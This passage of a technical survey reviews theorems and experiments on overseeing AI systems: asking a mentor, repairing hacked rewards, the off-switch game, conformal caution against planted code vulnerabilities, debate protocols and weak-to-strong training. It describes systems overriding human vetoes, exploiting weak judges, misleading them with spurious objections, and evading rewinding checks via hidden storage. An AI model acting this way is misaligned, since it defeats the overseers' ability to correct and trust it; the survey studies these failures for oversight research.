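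This construction requires a mentor whose choices can flip arbitrarily between neighbouring sections. Most real mentors presumably follow simpler rules, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and that new situations don't cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class can produce every pattern of choices. For rules of the form "take action 1 above some cut-off", it is 1, because no such rule takes action 1 at a low number and action 0 at a higher one.

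Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps it asks the mentor, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. At other steps it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has already taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, the learner takes it. Otherwise it asks.

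The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake minor, because local generalisation limits the harm of copying a nearby answer. The total extra risk is at most the expected number of mistakes times L times the permitted distance. With the right settings, both this risk and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question tend to zero as T grows. In the running example, a learner whose mentor always answers C never answers D, however high D's specified reward is.

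### When mistakes are irreversible

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where the learner must also earn reward, and where an action can permanently change what is possible later. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner without help can't tell which is which.

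Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing the learner with a good policy that starts from the learner's current state. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so a learner there has no further regret. In the 2025 paper, the mentor and the learner instead run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner doesn't, the learner's regret is T − 1.

The same algorithm works for this harder problem. If its extra risk, summed over all steps, is at most ε for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · ε. The proof splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse in those states. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its safety bound holds for all such payoff functions at once, including those that give the chance of moving into any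 particular set of states. The learner's states therefore stay statistically close to the mentor's.

The share of steps on which the system asks a question and the average shortfall in reward are both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table sets all constants and logarithmic factors to one.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question in a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
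|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the learner won't become self-sufficient in any realistic amount of time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that collecting a set of examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The assumptions are also hard to check. The learner needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps just above 3 millimetres, a learner that measures similarity by size will confidently copy the wrong answer. A better description of the spots would fix this, but the designer would have to know about the jump to provide one.

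The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner may have about the same chance.

Two earlier proposals use Bayesian inference instead of similarity. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment lets an adviser choose the action when acting alone might lead into a trap. If the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do better than the adviser, whereas the 2025 theorem guarantees only that the agent matches its mentor. But Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

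Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) propose a pessimistic agent that considers a set of plausible world models and picks the policy with the best worst case. It defers to a mentor less and less often, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. With high probability, it never causes an unprecedented kind of event. The theorem assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world, and the calculations are infeasible in complex environments. The performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor starting from wherever the agent has ended up, so by that measure alone an agent in a terrible situation it can't escape could count as successful. The agent maximises a given reward, so it remains exposed to errors in that reward.

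### Correcting the reward

A person who can't demonstrate good behaviour can sometimes still tell which of two attempts is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use such comparisons to repair a hand-written reward in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train a policy on the current reward, ask a person to compare its attempts with those of a reference policy, fit a correction to the reward, and repeat.

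The person's choices alone don't determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the trained policy answers D, the reference policy answers A, and the person prefers A. Raising A's score would explain this choice as well as lowering D's would. The method therefore penalises changes to the preferred response's score, and changes to either score if the original reward already ranked the pair correctly, so here it lowers D's score. Once D scores below A, the highest-scoring response is C, so one comparison has repaired the reward for practical purposes. Comparing random pairs can take much longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a problem with n actions in which random comparisons take n/2 attempts on average to find the crucial error, while their method finds it at once.

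But the method can also stop too early. Suppose the reference policy always answers A, and the specified reward of C is 0.5 instead of 0.8. After the correction to D, the trained policy answers B. The person confirms that B is better than A, which agrees with the specified reward, so the method stops without testing C.

The version with a regret bound avoids this by exploring. It keeps track of all the policies that could still be the best one. If comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, it compares the two candidates whose difference is most uncertain. Over T rounds, its regret grows no faster than

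κ · d · √T,

up to constants, logarithmic factors and terms that are usually smaller. Regret here is the average shortfall of the two compared policies against the best policy, summed over rounds. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound on average regret. The number of features is d, and κ grows exponentially with the range of possible returns, like the corresponding factor in the bound for chi-squared preference optimisation.

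The theorem assumes that the intended return is a weighted sum of known features, that the designer knows limits on the sizes of the weights and features, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The designer can partly test the Bradley–Terry assumption, but has no similar test for a missing feature. This form of the bound also requires knowing how the environment works. A second theorem drops that requirement for environments with a finite number of states, but its bound has extra terms that grow with the number of states and actions.

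Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the bound in three small random environments with 6 states, 3 actions and 4 steps per attempt. They misspecified each reward by adding a bonus to three state-action pairs. The optimal policies for these misspecified rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of intended return among all 729 policies, while the reference policy ranked at the 40th. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in all three environments.

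That supports the growth rate, but the theorem's constants make the bound too loose to be useful at this scale. After 50,000 rounds, the bound is roughly 80 million. Returns in these environments lie between −6 and 6, so regret couldn't exceed 600,000 even if every policy were as bad as possible. With the theorem's margin of uncertainty, the algorithm would also never have ruled out any policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore used a much smaller margin, after checking in separate runs that it kept the best policy among the candidates at least 99 per cent of the time. They say the test doesn't verify the theorem's constants.

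In larger experiments, they repaired the rewards in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. Their method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch and training on the original reward with an occupancy penalty. It worked about as well with a random reference policy, but failed in the tomato environment when the initial reward was random and therefore too uninformative to repair. In the glucose environment, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance.

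These experiments left out the extra exploration, so the regret bound doesn't cover them. A program that knew the intended reward made the comparisons, between 361 and 6,241 per round. Getting that many from human experts would be expensive.

Another theorem covers the version without exploration. It guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it gets at least as much intended reward as the reference policy. The theorem requires the person to compare every possible attempt by one policy with every possible attempt by the other, make no mistakes, and judge attempts by how far each decision fell short of the best available one. The repaired reward must also agree with every answer. Under these conditions, even the trained policy's worst attempt is at least as good as the reference policy's best. In the running example, the reference policy sometimes answers C, so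 the trained policy would always have to answer C. The simulated answers in the experiments were noisy and depended on total reward, so this theorem doesn't cover those results either.

### When a system gains by accepting a veto

A person can also block individual actions without changing the reward. But a capable system might avoid the veto if it expects to do better without one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) works out when a system that tries to maximise the intended reward, but is unsure what that reward is, would leave its off switch working.

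Let U be the intended reward from an action minus the reward from doing nothing. The system doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about it. Write P for the expected benefit, E[max(U, 0)], and N for the expected harm, E[max(−U, 0)]. The system has three options:

- acting without asking, with an expected value of P − N;
- switching itself off, with a value of 0;
- proposing the action and letting the person decide. A person who knows U allows the action only if U is positive, so the expected value is P.

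The gain from deferring is therefore

P − max(P − N, 0) = min(P, N).

The value of asking a person before acting is never negative. It is positive whenever the system assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm, and zero when the system assigns probability one to the action being good.

Suppose the system proposes to answer D, and leaving the prompt unanswered is worth 0.3, as before. The system thinks D is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so U is either 0.7 or −0.3. Then P is 0.63 and N is 0.03. The expected value is 0.60 if the system acts without asking and 0.63 if it defers. The gain is only 0.03, so asking is not worthwhile if the delay reduces the value by more than that.

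Human error can remove the gain as well. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, deferring is worth (1 − ε) · P − ε · N. When P is greater than N, this exceeds P − N only if

ε < N / (P + N).

| System's probability that D is bad | Gain from asking a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.4% |
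| 0 | 0 | none |

The more confident the system is, the more reliable the person has to be. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But D is in fact worth 0, so answering it without asking loses 0.3 compared with not answering. The theorem doesn't limit this loss, because it describes what the system expects, not what actually happens.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies systems that infer a person's preferences from a series of orders. If the person sometimes gives orders that go against their own preferences, a system with a correct model of them can serve them better by following the preferences it infers than by obeying every order. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, or is wrong about how rational they are, the system can mistake a sensible order for an error. Milli and colleagues suggest that systems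 should lean towards obedience and look for signs that their model is wrong.

The same happens with vetoes. Suppose the system estimates a 1 per cent chance that D is bad and a 5 per cent chance that people decide wrongly. After a veto, the chance that D is bad rises to 16 per cent by Bayes' rule. Going ahead still has an expected value of 0.54, so the system would override the veto if it could.

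In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person knows the reward and the system has to learn it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake removes the system's incentive to obey. If every reward that the system considers possible makes an action good, the system has to treat each veto of that action as a human error, and no number of vetoes can lead it to conclude that the action is bad.

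Designers can inspect the system's prior, but they can't check that it gives enough weight to the intended reward unless they know that reward. Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something easier to verify, such as one small component working correctly. A switch that the system can't disable or influence would avoid the incentive problem. A person would still have to recognise bad actions, which is harder when they can't judge the work without help.

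### Controlling the rate of bad outcomes

If people can recognise harm only afterwards, a system can still use their reports to adjust how cautious it is. Conformal decision theory provides a simple rule for this. Let λₜ be the level of caution at step t, ℓₜ the loss from 0 to 1 that somebody observes after the action, α the target rate of loss and η the step size. The rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α).

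Caution rises after a bad outcome and falls slightly after a good one. Adding up the changes over T steps, starting from λ₀, gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (η · T).

So the average can stay far above α only if caution keeps rising. Suppose that at some level λ̄ or above, the system always takes a fallback action that causes no loss. Caution then falls whenever it is at λ̄ or higher, and since one step can raise it by at most η, it can never exceed λ̄ + η. As long as it starts below that limit,

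average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T.

This result is unusually strong in that it holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It also requires no assumption about how the specified reward relates to the intended one.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the rule to an agent with several weaker overseers. Each overseer i gives every proposed action a a score qᵢ(a). The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback a₀:

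Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ · Δ(a), where U is now the agent's own score for the action, Δ is the penalty and λ is the caution level. The overseers needn't agree on what is good, but they must score every other action differently from the fallback. If harmful actions have a penalty of at least κ (unrelated to the κ in the regret bound) and score at most B higher than the fallback, a λ of B/κ is enough to prevent loss. If the overseers score harmful actions almost the same as the fallback, κ is small, so the system needs a larger λ and takes longer to reach the target.

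In the running example, let U be the specified reward, and suppose the overseers give C a penalty of 0.1 and D a penalty of 0.5. The system prefers D while λ is below 0.5 and C once λ reaches 0.5. A and B have the same penalty as C, so the system never chooses them, and it would use the fallback only at a much higher λ. The loss is 1 for answering D and 0 for answering C. With a target of 5 per cent, a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the system answers D six times, C 15 times and D once, then repeats a cycle of 19 Cs and one D forever.

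The rule keeps the rate of loss near the target even when a harmless and useful alternative is available, because every good outcome lowers caution until the next bad one. Setting α to zero would stop this, since the system would no longer answer D after the first five times.

### A test with planted vulnerabilities

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an AI agent wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort. For the highest-effort patch, there was a 50 per cent chance that the agent was told to insert a security vulnerability. The lowest-effort patch served as the fallback. Ten overseers, all instances of a smaller model, saw each patch and four random files from the project.

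For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and flipping a coin to choose between the highest-effort patch and the fallback. The coin is weighted to produce the same rate of vulnerabilities.

| Target rate | Vulnerable patches | Issues solved | Solved with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
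| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of vulnerabilities stayed close to the target or below it, as the theorem predicts. But out of 300 issues, the method solved only one to four more than the coin. The test is good evidence that feedback can control the rate, but only weak evidence that the overseers could tell which patches were vulnerable. With a 5 per cent target, the system solved only seven more issues than the fallback and deployed 15 vulnerable patches.

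The results were better in a text-based adventure game where the loss was the number of avoidable ethical violations. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent's average score was about the same as without oversight. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent after 100 steps, an excess the theorem allows in a short run.

### Unseen losses and the first disaster

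The update requires a report of each loss. In the software test, the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities, so they could tell the system at once whether it had chosen a vulnerable patch. Real vulnerabilities may take months to find. If every report arrives within D steps, the bound on the average loss rises by D/T, which is small when the run is long. Random errors in the reports also average out.

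Collecting more feedback does not reveal systematic errors in it. If people notice only half of all bad outcomes, a rule that holds the rate of reported losses to 5 per cent allows a true rate of 10 per cent. Checking for such errors would take a separate, more careful audit of some of the actions that seemed harmless.

The fallback has to be safe too. Leaving a prompt unanswered is usually safe, but an insulin pump that stops giving insulin can kill the patient. In the adventure game, which has no guaranteed safe action, Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the fallback and counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the theorem limits only avoidable harm.

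Even when both assumptions hold, the bound applies to an average, which counts the first loss no more than any other. If each loss were an irreversible catastrophe that occurred independently in 5 per cent of steps, the system would be exactly on target but would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate monitoring for those. Starting with caution at λ̄ or above doesn't solve the problem. If α is positive, caution falls until the system tries something other than the fallback, and if α is zero, the system always uses the fallback.

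## Supervising work that a person cannot check alone

Demonstrations, comparisons, vetoes and reports of harm depend on a person who can tell good work from bad. Nobody can do that quickly for a long proof, a large program or a summary of a thousand documents. Designers can ask people to check such work one step at a time, have a second AI system argue against the first, or train a strong system on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Theorems cover all three approaches, but most assume that the few human judgements involved are correct.

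### Labels for steps and labels for outcomes

Outcome supervision gives one score to the finished work, while process supervision scores every step, which takes far more human time. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. It was usually thought to be much harder, because step labels show where the work went wrong and a single score does not.

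In their setting, a reference policy makes n attempts at a task with H steps, and somebody records the total reward of each attempt, between 0 and 1. The learner considers |F| candidate rewards for individual steps and picks the one whose totals best fit the records. With probability 1 − δ, the learned reward then misjudges the expected total of any policy π by at most order

H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n).

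Here C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π visits a state and takes an action there to how often the reference policy does. Any algorithm designed for step labels can use the learned step rewards instead.

C compares single steps, not whole attempts. For example, a reference policy might toss a fair coin between two actions at each of 30 steps, where the actions don't affect the state. For a policy that always takes the first action, C is 2, but its one sequence of actions is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely as under the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a bound based on whole attempts would require labels in proportion to that billion, while this bound requires them in proportion to H³ · C, which is 54,000.

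The proof shows that errors at different steps can't cancel in the total and so go unnoticed. It uses the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the current state. If the errors before some common state varied a lot, the totals would be wrong too, because later steps don't depend on how the policy reached that state and so couldn't compensate.

For a language model that writes one token at a time, the state is the whole text so far. The last state therefore contains the whole attempt, so C rises to a billion in the example and the advantage disappears, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

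The theorem also assumes that the intended reward is among the candidates and that the recorded totals are correct. If graders can't judge finished work and overrate whatever looks polished, the learned reward will overrate it too. People may still be able to judge single steps well, which is a good reason to pay for step labels, but the theorem doesn't address it.

But even perfect step labels can miss a failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions that use a shortcut to reach the right answer to a science problem. For example, a solution can use bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving an interval, on a problem meant to test analysis, and every step can be correct. When the paper used a step checker to detect such shortcuts, only about 42 per cent of the flagged solutions had actually taken one.

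Developers can also score steps without human labels, by completing the work many times from a given point and recording how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's score should be the change it makes in the success rate. Suppose one opening move leads to a success rate of 0.9 that later steps can't alter, while another leads to 0.5, which the right next step raises to 1. The success rates after each step add up to 1.8 for the first move and 1.5 for the second, so training on them favours the worse move. Training on the changes favours the better move, because they add up to the final rate minus the starting rate.

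### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require two things of a debate protocol:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a debater who defends it honestly will probably win, whatever the opponent does.
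- Soundness: if the claim is false, a debater who attacks it honestly will probably win, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose an AI system reads eight customer complaints and reports that five describe a safety problem, but only four do (numbers 1, 3, 6 and 7). One debater defends the count of five. In each round it splits its count between the two halves of the disputed range, and a second debater chooses which half to contest.

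| Range in dispute | First debater's count | True count | How the first debater divides it | Second debater contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 1–4, 3 in 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 5–6, 1 in 7–8 | 5–6 |
| 5–6 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 5, 1 in 6 | 5 |

The person reads complaint 5, sees that it has nothing to do with safety, and declares the second debater the winner. When a count is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must also be wrong, so an honest opponent always has something to contest. When the count and every division are right, the first debater is right about whichever complaint the choices lead to. With a million complaints, the debate would take 20 rounds, and the person would still read only one complaint.

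Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for any computation whose steps follow fixed rules or consult human judgement. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does little work and the honest debater does little more than the computation requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 version, the honest debater might also have needed unlimited computing power.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much the judge has to read when a computation involves no human judgements. One debater writes down the result of every elementary operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits for s operations, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

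People's judgements differ, so the 2023 paper has a second protocol in which the first debater states the probability that a person would say yes. In its example of a literature review, the debater might say that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the result with the debater's figure.

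The number of human judgements needed doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it can be far too large to collect. It grows as K², where K limits how strongly the final answer depends on the probabilities of individual judgements. Even when K is 1, the debate protocol as written settles disputes about a probability to within 1/600 and uses about 20 million judgements. Just estimating a probability near one half that precisely takes about 350,000. With 20 million judgements, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60 per cent of the time, although repeating the debate raises this.

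### When neither debater can find the flaw

An honest debater can contest a false subclaim only if it knows which subclaim is false. Suppose the first debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false. The first debater then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these subclaims must be false, but finding it means factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This is called an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

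The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by requiring a complete written argument, in which a person could check every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to do without one. They first proposed their protocol in 2025, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how probable the subclaims are.
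3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim. The prover wins its bet if the estimator's next probabilities contradict the earlier one in the direction it predicted. At the last level, a human judgement settles the bet.

The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the argument as a whole a probability near zero. If the prover bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

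But an estimator could use the same trick against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The theorem therefore requires correct arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if misjudging each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ · ε. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most of the studies find this. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 12 steps, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 12.

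An honest prover with a stable argument of d levels earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 250,000 when ρ is 12. False arguments lose whether or not they are stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The paper suggests leaving mathematical proofs to computer proof checkers.

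The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For the 12 studies, this factor is about 69 billion, so the theorem is informative only for arguments that divide into a few subclaims at a time.

### Rewinding a single system

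Debate needs one honest debater, and a designer who trains both debaters the same way may end up with none. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites a proof that no protocol with a single untrusted system can efficiently check every computation that consults outside judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) overcomes this limit by checking only robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes such checks much more efficient.

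Suppose a system has read a million complaints and claims that at most half describe a safety problem, when 70 per cent do. Any list of answers that supports the claim must be wrong about at least 20 per cent of the complaints. The chance that 30 random checks find none of these errors is about 0.1 per cent.

This works only if the system can't adapt its answers to the checks. Once the system's answers are fixed, the checker saves its state, asks about one complaint, then restores the saved state before asking about the next, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset. The full protocol also verifies that the stated result follows from the answers, which matters when the computation does more than count.

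In a test with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the largest computation made 67 million queries. The checker made about 80, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. Guan and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They selected images on which the result was robust, and since the computation was a simple majority vote, the checker could have estimated the result without help by sampling a similar number of answers. Many useful results aren't robust. In the debate about eight complaints, for example, changing one judgement changed the count.

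Chiesa and colleagues propose attaching a digital signature to each judgement, so that the system can't invent any. Their method requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust result. But someone still has to make and sign every judgement the computation uses, so it saves only the checker's time.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one in the hope of outperforming it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the student's gain to its disagreement with its supervisor. When the models predict numbers and all errors are mean squared errors,

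student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's from the class of functions the student can represent. If this class is convex (it contains every average of its members) and includes the intended function, the lines from the student's function to the supervisor's and to the intended one meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

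Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is neatly formatted. The supervisor overrates formatting, while the student can only score content.

| Answer | Intended score | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neatly formatted | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.05, the disagreement between supervisor and student is 0.04, and the student's error is 0.01. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it can't represent the supervisor's bias towards formatting. It can represent the supervisor's general tendency to score too high, so it copies that mistake. A more flexible student would copy both mistakes and be no more accurate than the supervisor.

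Disagreement alone isn't evidence of improvement, though. If the intended scores were 0.5 and 0.9, the supervisor would be exactly right and the same disagreement of 0.04 would be the student's error. The designer can measure the disagreement without correct labels, but needs to know the intended function to tell these cases apart.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They also prove a version for weighted averages of k strong models, because neural networks rarely form a convex class. This version has an extra error that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds lower bounds on the student's error. The supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) limit the student's performance,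 and training for too long makes the student imitate the supervisor's mistakes. Experiments with language models supported these conclusions.

### The assumptions compared

The table applies four of the report's five questions to these theorems.

| Method | Main assumptions | Can anyone check them? | Human effort | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Correct totals, good coverage, intended reward among the candidates | Coverage sometimes, the rest rarely | One label per attempt | Error in a policy's expected reward |
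| Doubly-efficient debate | One honest debater who can predict human judgements, and an argument people could check in full | Predictions yes, honesty no | A fixed number of judgements per debate | Chance that the wrong side wins |
| Prover–estimator debate | A stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer | Partly, from the prover's average payoff, if the estimator plays nearly as well as possible | One judgement per debate, but many debates | Average payoff, and accuracy at equilibrium |
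| Rewinding | A robust result and no outside storage | Storage yes, robustness by analysing the computation | About 1/ε judgements | Chance of accepting a wrong result |
| Weak-to-strong training | Intended function in a convex class | No | Whatever the weak supervisor needed | Student's error relative to the supervisor's |

Notably, the guarantees do not cover mistakes that people make consistently, training that falls short of the best strategy, or aims that a system can pursue while giving correct answers.

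### Judges who repeat the same mistake

The debate theorems treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. Suppose 2 per cent of complaints are of a kind that the person judging the complaint debate mistakes for safety problems. A debater can defend only one count against every challenge, the count this person would have reached by reading every complaint, which is too high by 2 per cent of the complaints. A debater who defends the true count loses, because the opponent can steer the dispute to a complaint that the person misjudges.

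A claim about the majority would usually survive an error of that size, but a long proof might not, because one wrongly accepted step is enough to invalidate it. The 2023 paper allows for judgements that vary at random and leaves consistent errors as an open problem. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a remedy.

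A jury of AI judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested such juries and found that the judges' errors were strongly correlated. For one small model, accuracy was 46.3 per cent with one judge, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt.

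Carro and colleagues also tested human judges, using pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single system argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These are real gains, but guessing would give 50 per cent, and the study was designed so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

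### From the best strategy to a trained system

A completeness or soundness theorem shows that a good strategy exists, but training has to find it. For prover–estimator debate, the 2026 paper proves that the prover answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. The theorem allows for approximate equilibria, but with ρ = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy requires both players to be within about 0.0000024 of their best average payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. The assumptions about the prover's arguments must also hold on all but about the same fraction of questions.

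The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It constructs one with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step and could take exponential computing time. So a good estimator of limited size exists, but training might never produce it.

Experiments are more encouraging than these numbers suggest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to exploit it, and accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent before declining. When the model was also trained to critique its own solutions, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a designer without correct answers can't see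 when accuracy starts to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer ones. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

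*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge without any training. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. A designer could test for both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers, although five pairs are too few to establish that they predict when a critic will help. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

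One response to the gap between theory and training is to list every assumption that a safety argument depends on. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with debate as one component. Elasky and colleagues explain that it assumes that debate supplies a trustworthy reward, that training converges and explores enough, and that obfuscated arguments stay under control. The prover–estimator paper, which shares an author with the safety case, says that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill".

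### Correct answers with other aims

Even perfect training wouldn't determine everything a debater does. A true claim usually has many true arguments for it, and a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. In the complaint debate, it could support a correct count mainly with complaints that make one supplier look bad.

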